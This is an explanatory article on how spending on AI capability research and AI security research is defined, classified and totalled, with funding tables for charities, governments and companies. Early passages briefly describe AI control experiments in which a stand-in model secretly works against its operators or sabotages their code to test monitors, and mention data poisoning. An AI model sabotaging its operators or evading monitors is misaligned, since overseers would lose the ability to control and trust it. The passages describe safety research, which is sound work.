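# Measuring investment in AI capability research and AI security research, and why spending totals can mislead

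## Capability research, security research and what "investment" means

Capability research is meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more, or to do the same work more cheaply. Security research is meant to prevent harm from AI. Broadly defined, it includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), safeguards against misuse, tests for dangerous abilities, and protecting the systems themselves from theft and tampering. Companies, governments and charities pay for both kinds of research, and people often judge whether AI is becoming more secure by comparing how much each receives.

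### The two kinds of research

Much capability research is a search for better designs. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, displaced an older type called the LSTM. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement that the transformer used computing power 6.3 times as efficiently as the LSTM when training took 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficiently with thirty times as many operations. Gains like this can make a system more capable without new hardware, as the Center for AI Safety points out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. Other teams work on hardware. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google in 2026 because his team was developing chips to make AI "much faster and cheaper" and he thought progress was already too fast. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints his notice in *The AI Preference Cascade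 Reaches Farther*.

*How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes several kinds of security research. Some researchers look for defences against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data to gain some control over what the model later does. Others work on AI control, which addresses the possibility that a model is working against its own operators. A red team (people who play the attacker) puts a stand-in for such a model into a mock-up of a real workplace, and the researchers test whether their monitors and human auditors catch it. The institute also wants ways to reward the right behaviour in tasks too hard for people to judge efficiently.

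The terminology varies. The institute uses "security" in its title and "safety and security" in its text. Chan and colleagues also use both words. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economist's model of how an AI company should divide its computing power, refers only to safety research, meaning work that makes models less likely to cause harm. To a computer-security specialist, "security" might mean only keeping intruders away from the model's files. Figures for "safety spending" and "security spending" may therefore cover different work. People also disagree about what work to include, especially when research makes a system both safer and more useful.

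Most countries' statisticians take their definition of research from the *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the standard guide to measuring research and development (R&D), maintained by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It defines R&D as creative and systematic work that people undertake to increase the stock of knowledge and to devise new applications of it. Under the manual's second chapter, *Concepts and definitions for identifying R&D* (2015), work counts as R&D only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Routine blood tests at a medical check-up don't qualify, but a special programme of blood tests on patients taking a new drug does. By the same reasoning, inventing a new filter for dangerous chatbot requests is research, while running an existing filter on new traffic is not. A company could easily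 record both as safety spending.

### From money to protection

Money buys inputs: researchers' time, computing power, data, and access to the models under study. Researchers use these inputs to produce results, which are findings, methods or tools that other people can use. A result protects people when someone applies it to a system that could do harm, and only as long as it keeps working there.

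A university team might receive £200,000, the largest grant the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund gives, to build a monitor that catches AI agents sabotaging their operators' code. How much working time and computing the grant buys depends on salaries and chip prices. The team may also need access to the leading AI companies' code and infrastructure, which it may not be able to buy. The institute wants control experiments to mirror those systems, and an outside team can copy them only as far as the companies let it see them.

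The research itself may also fail. Uncertainty is one of the OECD's five tests for R&D, so a project that could not fail would hardly qualify. The OECD acknowledges that R&D outputs are difficult to identify and measure, because their effects may take a long time to appear and may occur elsewhere, for people other than those who did the work.

Even if the monitor works, a developer still has to install it. Chan and colleagues distinguish a company's capacity to oversee its AI systems from the oversight it carries out, because a company may forgo oversight due to cost or negligence. Ensuring that a model is monitored is close to impossible once its developer publishes the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), because anyone can then run a copy without the monitor. The monitor may also become unreliable as AI advances, since the AI Security Institute does not expect present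 control methods to work reliably past a certain level of capability.

A spending total measures only the first step in this process. Counts of researchers or computing hours measure the next step, the inputs, but not results or protection. Capability research follows the same steps, except that it ends with a more capable or cheaper system.

### Flows, promises, working time and prices

The 2008 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international rules for calculating GDP, reclassified R&D spending from an expense to an investment, meaning the purchase of an asset. The OECD describes this asset as a capital stock of knowledge. Each year's spending adds to the stock, so two fields that spend the same amount this year can have very different stocks. If both spend $100 million a year, but one has done so for ten years and the other for two, the first has $1 billion of work behind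 it and the second $200 million. The true gap is probably smaller, because some of the older work will be out of date. Gan uses the same idea in a model of an AI company, where safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers every later risk, so knowledge acquired earlier reduces more of the risks.

Reports of funding often mix lump sums with yearly flows. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, a newspaper column from September 2026, the AI Security Institute got £240 million from the British government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. At that rate, the larger sum would last a little over three and a half years. The column puts the equivalent US agency's budget at $10 million a year, which is comparable to the £66 million because both are annual figures. Totals raised by companies cause the same problem. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*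 (Singh, 2026) gives $8 billion as the reported total funding of Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded in 2024 by Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist. Investors have put in that amount since the founding, and the company may take years to spend it. The company also intends to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them, so it is unclear how to classify the money.

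Pledges are an even less direct measure of spending. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured up to then, over four years, for the alignment of superintelligent AI. Recording the whole pledge under 2023 assigns four years of computing to one year, before any experiments have run. Government contract figures can also overstate spending. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* puts the "potential value" of US federal AI contracts in one industry category at $5 million for existing contracts and $2.2 billion for new ones. Potential value is the amount a contract could reach, and the government may end up paying much less.

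People need a unit as well. Plenty of researchers split their week between security and other work, so a plain headcount exaggerates the effort, while a count of full-time specialists misses part of it. The OECD prefers the full-time equivalent (FTE): the hours that people actually spend on R&D in a period, usually a year, divided by the hours that a full-time worker conventionally works in that period. For a group,

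FTE = F + H / S

where F is the number of people working full-time on the research, H the total hours that everyone else gives to it, and S the standard hours of one full-time worker. Imagine a company with four full-time security researchers and ten engineers who each give a fifth of their time. With a standard year of 1,800 hours, the engineers contribute 3,600 hours between them, and the company has 4 + 3,600/1,800 = 6 FTE. A journalist could truthfully report four people, or fourteen. The OECD adds that nobody can count for more than one FTE in a year, however long their hours, and it advises statisticians to check whether anyone below 0.1 FTE, about twenty working days, made a significant contribution.

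Last, prices change. A research price index tracks the price of a fixed basket of research inputs, and dividing spending by the index gives real spending, which measures what the money bought. A general inflation index is a poor substitute. *National Institutes of Health research project grant inflation 1998 to 2021* separates price rises across the whole economy from those particular to biomedical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, publishes both a general index and a biomedical one on its page *Gross Domestic Product (GDP) Price Index*. The biomedical index indicates how much the NIH budget must change to keep its purchasing power.

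The NIH's budget shows how correcting for price changes can turn an apparent rise in funding into a fall. Congress and the President doubled the budget in five years, to $27.167 billion in fiscal year 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding*. It rose again by 3 to 9 per cent in every year from 2016 to 2023. But Sekar and Angert (2026), analysts at the same service, estimate that the 2026 budget is 10.3 per cent below the 2003 budget after correcting for biomedical research prices.

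Smaller changes can mislead too. The US government's price index for R&D of all kinds, available in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* series, stood at 111.981 in 2021 and 123.792 in 2025. A laboratory whose budget grew from $100 million to $110 million over those four years had real spending, in 2021 prices, of

$110 million × 111.981 / 123.792 = $99.5 million

and so was buying slightly less research than before. Neither index isolates the prices that AI laboratories pay for staff and chips.

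### Who makes the comparison, and for what

Donors look for neglected work because they expect an extra dollar to do the most where there is little other funding. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* can help them find it. It reports that independent AI safety groups in China have basically no money, although the country has 539 billionaires. The pool of donors may soon grow. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects many employees of the leading AI developers to become very rich as their companies go public. Leicht is writing about money for policy campaigns, but these employees could also fund research.

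AI companies have to divide a budget whether or not they publish the result. Anthropic, in a filing that Gan quotes, describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Gan's model starts with 50 per cent of computing power going to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. These shares are assumptions, not measurements of any company, but they illustrate that a larger share for safety research leaves less for customers or capability research. Chan and colleagues want companies to track researcher time, headcount by team and the uses of computing power, partly so that managers can tell whether to put more into safety research and oversight.

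Outsiders use such numbers to judge whether AI companies are sincere about safety. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* concludes from staff numbers that they do not, citing a few hundred people working to make the systems safe.

Governments are considering laws that would fix the proportions. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggests that the US government could make companies reserve, for example, at least 70 per cent of their computing power for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research whose results they publish. That would leave at most 5 per cent for capability research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes setting danger thresholds for automated AI research and giving companies that cross one incentives to move resources into spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer.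 Such proposals raise the question of how much a society should be willing to pay for AI safety in total. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* applies the methods used to value airbags and arrives at a figure well above present spending.

All of these people need somebody to collect the two figures on the same terms. One objection to the comparison is that this is hard to do, whether the unit is money, researchers' time or computing power. The other is that even accurate totals may not show which field is advancing faster, because a result may require far more resources in one field than in the other.

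## Deciding which research counts as security research

Analysts have to classify each project as capability or security research before they can total the spending on each. The OECD's five tests determine whether work is research, but not whether it is security research. People use three rules to decide that. A purpose rule classifies a project by what it is for, a team rule by who carries it out, and an effect rule by what it changes. Designing a faster chip is capability research under all three, but the classification of much of the work that AI companies publish as safety research depends on the rule used.

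### The purpose rule

The OECD classifies government research budgets by purpose. In its example, a defence ministry funds research on fuel cells to power remote military posts. The OECD records the money under defence rather than energy, because the budget figures are meant to show what governments are trying to achieve. By the same reasoning, research into making models write better code is security research if the funder wants the code to replace software that attackers can break into.

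The OECD takes the purpose of research from the funder's budget, because the people doing the research are the least likely to state it. This works less well for AI companies, which mostly fund their own research. When they do, the only statement of purpose comes from the company that outsiders want to judge.

Projects can also have several purposes. A government might pay for an aircraft mainly for its air force, but also to encourage exports and help civil aviation. In its international figures, the OECD counts all the money under the primary objective. Countries can also record secondary objectives, but people comparing the figures may then forget that some projects appear twice. The OECD's fourteen headings include health, energy and defence but not AI, so official budget statistics contain no ready-made figure for AI capability research or AI security research.

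Two careful readers sorting papers by purpose would probably produce similar totals but disagree about a fair number of papers. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to screen the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Where a paper seemed to concern safety or ethics, a model classified that concern as a side note, a co-equal goal or the main goal, and Silva dropped the side notes. On a sample of these papers, a second model with the same instructions agreed 85 per cent of the time about which to keep. Some of that agreement is luck, because most papers were kept. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.46, though another statistic that is more reliable when most items fall into one category gave 0.79.

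### The team rule

Classifying research by team takes less work. A company adds up its security team's budget, or a journalist counts the people on the team. The OECD's version of this, the institutional approach, assigns all of a unit's research resources to the unit's sector. In a functional approach, the unit instead reports how its resources are divided between different kinds of work. Statisticians can combine the two approaches, for instance by asking only large organisations for a breakdown.

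That combination would suit AI. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected safety papers from organisations ranging from Redwood Research, a small non-profit that specialises in safety, to Google Research and Meta. Classing all of Redwood's work as security research would cause little error, but doing the same for Meta would be badly wrong, so somebody has to sort Meta's projects one by one.

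Even inside a company, counting the security team's work as security research leaves out security work by people outside the team and includes the team's other work.

### The effect rule

Research intended to make AI safer doesn't always do so. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) therefore proposed that safety researchers show that their work improves safety relative to general capability, meaning things like accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. A more intelligent model may make fewer mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. If a method raises both a model's safety score and its intelligence, nobody can be sure that the overall risk has fallen.

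Hendrycks and Mazeika's main example is anomaly detection, flagging inputs unlike a model's training data so that an operator can step in. They plotted the accuracy of image-recognition models on ImageNet, a standard photo-labelling test, against how well the same models detected anomalies. Among ordinary models, the two rose together. A team could therefore improve anomaly detection just by training a more accurate model, but that model would be no safer than expected for its accuracy. The plot also showed that a method could improve detection without substantially improving accuracy, which they would count as a safety improvement.

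They give no formula, but a simple one captures the idea:

credit = ΔS − b × ΔC

Here ΔS is the change in the safety score, ΔC is the change in the capability score, and b is the number of safety points that usually come with one point of capability. Suppose b is 0.5. A method that adds 4 points of accuracy and 2 points of detection gets 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0. A method that adds 3 points of detection and no accuracy gets 3.

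Both researchers later helped to test how common the problem is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined twelve capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety tests. Scores on MT-Bench, an "alignment" test that measures how well a chatbot's answers suit human preferences, had a 78.7 per cent correlation with capability. The average correlation between two capability tests was 67.5 per cent, so MT-Bench tracked capability more closely than capability tests usually track each other. Other safety tests did not, and Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which would. The models are from 2024 and earlier, and newer ones may show a different pattern. The result is still evidence against relying on intuition to decide which research makes AI safer.

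The effect rule is better suited to judging methods than to classifying budgets, because effects appear after the money is spent and some projects fail. The OECD counts research with negative results as research, but a strict effect rule would drop failed security projects from the security total. Security research would then look cheaper per result than it is.

### Where published counts draw the line

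Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, selected papers by source and purpose. They collected papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI had put on their websites, or whose first author worked at one of the three. Using the titles and abstracts, and sometimes the full text, they kept those relevant to building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. They assigned each of the resulting 80 papers to the research area that fit it best. Human feedback was the largest area, with 31 papers, followed by mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's learned numbers produce its answers, with 19.

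The count left out research on correcting systems already in use, making models harder to steal, and using AI to defend computers against AI-enabled attacks, all of which would be security research on a broad definition. It also could not include work that the companies kept private or released other than as a paper. Companies have good reasons to withhold some research, since publishing a defence may help attackers defeat it, and a method that makes a model both safer and more capable is worth hiding from competitors. Such dual-purpose research may therefore make up a smaller share of the companies' published research than of all their research.

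*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) later counted company papers using a wider definition, which included reliability, policy research and work on systems already in use. It found 383 safety and reliability papers from five companies between January 2020 and March 2025. The difference between 80 and 383 doesn't measure growth, because the two counts cover different companies, years and kinds of work.

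Applying two definitions to the same papers is a better test of how much the definition matters. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to find safety papers, and defined safety broadly enough to include robustness and formal verification. Silva confined safety to aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and matched 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. Only 27.3 per cent of them met Silva's definition. Silva classed another 31 per cent as reliability and 32.1 per cent as general machine learning, partly because some papers use words like "safe" in a different technical sense. The two classifications agreed on 81.1 per cent of the ethics papers, so the disagreement is mainly about what counts as safety.

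### Hard cases

**Training from human feedback.** People compare a model's answers, and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers first developed the technique for safety and that it also makes models more helpful. Raters like chatbots that are polite, but they also like ones that summarise and code well. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that training on such preferences can amount to making a model more intelligent, and the MT-Bench result supports them. But a team could use human feedback narrowly, to teach a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, so it makes more sense to classify each project than the whole technique. Without the human-feedback papers, Delaney and colleagues' count would fall from 80 to 49.

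Much interpretability research is basic research, and the OECD accepts that people doing basic research may not know its applications when they fill in a survey. This makes the purpose rule hard to apply. Silva counts general insight into how models reason as safety research, even when the model is a toy, but classifies explanations for people affected by an AI system as ethics. General insight could as reasonably count as capability research, because engineers might use it to build a better model. Under the effect rule, it does not count until somebody uses it.

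Dangerous-capability evaluations have a clear purpose, and experts value them. In *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), 53 specialists rated areas from a list of 105, and six of the ten most promising areas concerned better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. (Often only three or four people rated an area, so the exact order means little.) Yet an evaluation doesn't change the model it tests, so the formula above gives it zero. Hendrycks and Mazeika would probably reject that answer, since they call it simplistic to demand that all safety work reduce risk directly. The top area in the survey, forecasting which abilities appear as models grow, would be just as useful to a team planning a more capable model. Running an established evaluation on each new model is routine testing, even when research staff do it.

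Robustness research aims to keep systems working when inputs are strange or hostile. Silva counts work on attacks against language models and AI agents as safety, but work on attacks against narrow vision models as reliability. Silva would therefore leave a defence against doctored road signs out of the safety total but include a similar defence for a chatbot, whereas Roytburg and Miller would include both.

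**AI that finds software flaws** can help a defender repair a program or an attacker break into it. The developer may well say the tool is for defence, but its effect depends on who uses it first. A model that gets better at finding flaws has probably become a better programmer too. Delaney and colleagues excluded AI for cyber defence from their count. Someone who includes it also has to decide whether the harm comes from AI, because a flaw in a hospital's software endangers patients whether or not the intruder uses AI. As with the chatbot filter, a company could count the cost of developing the tool but not the cost of running it on its own code every night.

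### Costs that belong to both kinds of research

The cost of dual-purpose research is hard to divide between capability and security. For example, a $10 million training experiment might make a model better at both chemistry and refusing to help make poisons. If the chemistry gain alone would have cost $8 million and the refusals alone $6 million, the company's security spending could be counted as $6 million, or as the $2 million that the refusals added to the cost of the chemistry work.

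The OECD faces a similar problem with expensive prototypes. The first of a new line of icebreakers may serve researchers while it also breaks ice, and the OECD counts only the extra cost of the experimental features as R&D. If the company treats capability as the main job and security as the extra, security cost

$10 million − $8 million = $2 million

If the company treats security as the main job, the extra cost of capability is $10 million − $6 million = $4 million, which leaves $6 million for security. Both calculations are correct, but security's share is 20 per cent in the first and 60 per cent in the second. The company could also take the $4 million it saved by running the two projects together and divide that saving equally, which puts security at $4 million. Dividing the total bill in proportion to the projects' separate costs puts security at about $4.3 million.

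An accountant can rule out any figure below $2 million or above $6 million, because one side would then pay more than its work would have cost alone. These limits depend on guesses about what two experiments that nobody ran would have cost. The experiment itself doesn't determine a figure within the range, so the best choice depends on the question. A manager deciding whether to drop the refusal work needs the $2 million figure, because that is what dropping it would save.

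### One portfolio under three rules

A hypothetical company spends $100 million on six research projects. It describes its human-feedback training and its flaw-finding tool as security work, but its product teams run both, and in tests both mainly raise general capability. It sells its robustness work to business customers as dependability, but in tests that work improves resistance to attack and does not raise general capability.

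| Project | Cost ($ million) | By purpose | By team | By effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model design | 45 | Capability | Capability | Capability |
| Training from human feedback | 20 | Security | Capability | Capability |
| AI that finds software flaws | 15 | Security | Capability | Capability |
| Interpretability | 10 | Security | Security | None yet |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 5 | Security | Security | None |
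| Robustness to hostile prompts | 5 | Capability | Capability | Security |
| **Security share** | | **50%** | **15%** | **5%** |

The share varies tenfold even though the company's spending is the same in every column. More than half of this budget goes to hard cases, so the share would vary less for a company that spends a smaller part of its budget on them.

Suppose the interpretability team's findings help engineers remove a dangerous fault a year later. The security share by effect for the earlier year then rises retroactively from 5 to 15 per cent. It now equals the share by team, but only the interpretability project appears in both totals. Two surveys could therefore report the same percentage while measuring largely different work.

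The company could avoid choosing a rule by publishing separate figures of $45 million for capability alone, $15 million for security alone, and $40 million for dual-purpose research (human feedback, flaw-finding and robustness). Readers would then know that the security share is between 15 and 55 per cent, depending on how much of the dual-purpose research they count as security. A single percentage would not show this.

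### Objections to dividing research at all

Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear boundary between safety and capability research, and some people think drawing one does harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika's own method depends on telling the two apart, but they warn against setting safety against capability and want the two groups of researchers to cooperate, as information-security engineers do with other software engineers. They add that building safety features in from the start costs less than adding them late in a system's development. Spending on built-in safety is the hardest kind to separate in the accounts, so if outsiders grade a company on its separate security budget, the company has a reason to add safety later, when the spending is easier to see.

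Silva has a different objection, that leading AI companies define safety to cover catastrophes but leave racial discrimination to ethics. Of the 2,182 papers that Silva finally classed as safety research, 8 mentioned race. Silva concedes that the study's own definitions class most research on social bias as ethics, which accounts for part of this result. But that supports the point that a definition can exclude research on harm to a whole class of victims from the total. Anyone who publishes a figure for security spending should say whether it includes research on, for example, biased hiring software.

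The figures can still be useful despite these good reasons for caution. The OECD lets countries choose which stage of government spending to record, from the first budget vote to the final payment, but asks them to use the same one consistently. An imperfect rule for classifying research can likewise show a change over time if people apply it the same way each year. Under Silva's strict rule, safety papers grew from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Each year's figure was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher under a looser first screening, but the upward trend was the same. The rate of growth is much less certain. The strict figures rose about thirteenfold, whereas adding 1.5 to 2 points to the 2020 and 2025 figures gives a rise of only three- or fourfold.

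A trend is also reliable only if the labels keep the same meaning. If the invented company moves its human-feedback staff into the security team, the security share measured by team jumps from 15 to 35 per cent, although everyone is doing the same work. A company could do this deliberately or simply because it reorganised. If it keeps a list of projects and their costs as well as the totals, someone can reclassify the earlier years to match.

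## Adding up the money

Money for security research comes from charitable funders, governments and the AI companies themselves. Charitable funders publish most of their grants, while companies publish very little about what they spend on security, so a total based on public figures mainly counts charitable grants. Company accounts include more information about spending on capability research, but they combine it with other costs.

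### Charitable funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what thirteen funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and what they expect to give in 2026. Manifund is a platform where donors fund projects in public, and it keeps the list mainly for people looking for grants. The list gives no totals, but as of 1 November 2026 its entries added up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

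| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Plan for catastrophic risks of all kinds |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target on a page since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | 100 | Target in a job posting |
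| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Recommended grants |
| Seven others | 32 | 138 | Mostly estimates and part-year figures |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It gave 72 per cent of the 2025 total, so an error in its row could affect that total more than errors in all the other rows.

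Manifund calculated the $409 million from Coefficient's public database by adding $324.3 million from a fund for AI and $85.0 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks. In mid-September 2026, the second figure was still $97.0 million, so the total for 2025 fell by $12 million in two weeks, about nine months after the year ended. Manifund suspects that Coefficient re-dated or reclassified some grants.

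The database also omits a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute. Together these come to at least $240 million, about as much as all 75 grants the database listed for the AI fund in 2026. For 2025, Coefficient says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, more than the total recorded for the AI fund that year.

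Some money appears in two rows. In 2025 Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety and now makes grants of its own. Another fund on the list made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund's platform. Manifund thinks such overlaps make little difference to the total, and the figures support that. Dropping BlueDot, Manifund and Lightcone Commons (a new service several listed donors use to choose grants) from the 2026 column would lower the total by only $64 million, or 3.5 per cent.

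Counting plans is a much bigger problem. The five largest figures in the 2026 column are all targets, limits or estimates, and they make up 89 per cent of it. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks, some of which have nothing to do with AI, and Macroscopic also gives to animal welfare. In August the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* listed Longview, which advises wealthy donors, as giving $350 million in 2026. By November the figure was $200 million, and that $150 million drop is more than the seven smallest funders together expect to give.

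The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had several different funding totals at once. It planned to invest more than $1 billion across all its programmes within a year. By late September 2026, it had announced $815 million, approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy report that Manifund cites. Those sums include money for medical research and other causes. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", the programme closest to security research, but by November it had not published a list of them.

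Many of the grants do not pay for research. By 1 November BlueDot had given away $9.15 million, including $5.65 million to help people change careers to work on AI safety or biosecurity. Coefficient funds courses, events, co-working spaces and media. It also funds research about AI that doesn't directly make any system safer. For example, it funds Epoch AI, which studies trends in the AI industry, including what companies spend. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* shows $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient in October 2026 and $2.74 million in March for a public tracker of data centres.

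The 2025 total therefore understates charitable giving, because it omits some grants, but it may overstate charitable spending on research. Coefficient's $351 million includes money for building up the field, so it spent less than that on research that year.

A newer form of giving may be even harder to classify. Coefficient has begun investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so it has no financial stake in the AI policies it supports. The malaria charity reports that Coefficient may have put several hundred million dollars into such companies by the end of 2027. An analyst who sorts grants by recipient could easily count money invested in AI security companies as spending on malaria.

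### Larger totals for the same donors

Critics of these donors publish much larger figures. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. Fortune (2025) reported that she traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. David Sacks, then an AI adviser to President Trump, cited her research to argue that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured.

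That sum covers many years of giving and includes efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk, which is a broader category than research. It doesn't contradict Manifund's figure of $566 million for one year. Including Bankman-Fried also complicates the total, because FTX's research fund had committed about $30 million to AI safety projects when the exchange collapsed in 2022, and its grantees suddenly lost their support. A list of commitments would include grants that FTX never paid in full.

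The Bull Moose Project, another critic, gives much higher figures. Its report put the network's spending at $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion in public pledges, according to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. The report also counted more than $611 million in political donations. Adding the pledges to the spending gives $43.7 billion, or 77 times Manifund's total for 2025, but most of that money is only pledged and some of the rest went to election campaigns.

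Manifund's Trace database records a cumulative $3.5 billion of AI safety funding from more than 800 funders, with grants going back to 2007. This total is the fairer comparison with the Bull Moose Project's $5.9 billion, since both cover more than one year. The $611 million in political donations explains at most about a quarter of the $2.4 billion gap between them.

Estimates of yearly giving also differ, but by less. ChinaTalk puts Western AI safety philanthropy at $250 million to $600 million a year and predicts well over $1 billion within a year. Manifund's 2025 total falls near the top of that range. *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), a white paper that the Paris Peace Forum produced with CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives a lower figure of about $200 million. That figure is probably lower only because it is out of date. It is based on a book chapter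 published in 2025, and the paper's related total of $330 million in Open Philanthropy grants runs only to 2023.

### Governments

Mint reported that the British AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about £66 million, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. Its US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets $10 million. Together they have about a sixth of what Manifund's funders gave in 2025.

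The American budget could grow. In June 2026 two members of Congress released a draft bill that would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. An authorisation only permits the spending, and Congress would still have to vote to provide the money. Transformer doubted that the bill would pass, because House Democrats had signalled strong opposition and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical. The $100 million is only a proposal, so counting it as funding would overstate the budget.

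Neither institute spends its whole budget on research, because both also do routine testing. CAISI has assessed dozens of advanced models, some in classified settings. The Paris Peace Forum says the wider US security effort covers evaluation and defence but does not fund outside research. The British institute, by contrast, has one of the largest public grant programmes in the field.

Other countries' budgets are even harder to compare:

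- Germany approved an AI security institute in June 2026, and Japan has widened the duties of the one it already had. Both evaluate models, and neither pays for outside research so far.
- Canada's institute has a research programme of about C$27 million for AI safety in general. Separately, Canada's research council and its signals-intelligence agency together fund projects worth several million dollars each.
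- Italy set aside up to €1 billion for AI and cybersecurity in 2025. The money reaches companies as venture capital, so little or none of it pays for open research.

Ranked by the size of their announcements, Italy would come far ahead of Britain.

Governments, charities and companies also pay into the same funds. The British institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund worth more than £27 million. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences (also on Manifund's list), Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Nobody has published how much each backer gave. If every contributor reported its own share and the institute reported the whole, the money would appear twice in a world total.

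China's security research is mostly missing from such totals, partly for legal reasons. ChinaTalk explains that a 2016 law places charities under the leadership of the Communist Party, and that donors mostly support education, health and other causes the state already approves. Another 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner. Over the following years, many Chinese nonprofits went from raising 80 to 90 per cent of their money abroad to raising that share at home.

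The Chinese state therefore pays for most of the work, through institutions that also do other things. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trains models to advance capabilities. Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme but also develops the InternLM family of models. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the British institute, started in 2025 with no budget of its own, as a network of people already employed at universities and other institutes. A table of such institutes' budgets would show zero for China, even though other institutions are paying Chinese researchers to do the work. The true figure is unknown, and counting only grants or dedicated institutes will not reveal it.

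### Security research inside companies

Outsiders who want to know what an AI company spends on security usually have to estimate it from staff numbers. The basic calculation is

spending = people on the safety team × salary × overhead

where overhead covers everything else an employer pays for, such as taxes, insurance, offices and computing. An older estimate of this kind covered four companies, at a time when Anthropic had only 164 employees.

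| Company | Safety team | Typical salary | Cost per person | Estimated yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |

The midpoint of each team's range gives totals of $5 million, $7.5 million, $15 million and $3 million for the four companies, or $30.5 million altogether. The original estimate, which also included uncertainty in salaries and overheads, was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

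The weakest number in this calculation is the overhead multiplier, a rule of thumb of roughly 2 based on the tax returns of two nonprofits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's total spending was 1.6 times its wage bill, and Redwood Research's was 3.3 times. Nonprofits of that size cannot run experiments on the scale of a leading AI company, so the multiplier leaves out most of what a company's safety team spends on computing. The estimate's author expected it to be too low for this reason.

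Later figures from Anthropic give a sense of how much is missing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported the company's estimate that safety work took about 6 per cent of its AI research and development computing in one week of July 2026. In the first half of that year, Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use, or about $229 million a week. Six per cent of that is nearly $14 million a week, close to the older method's estimate of $15 million for Anthropic for a whole year.

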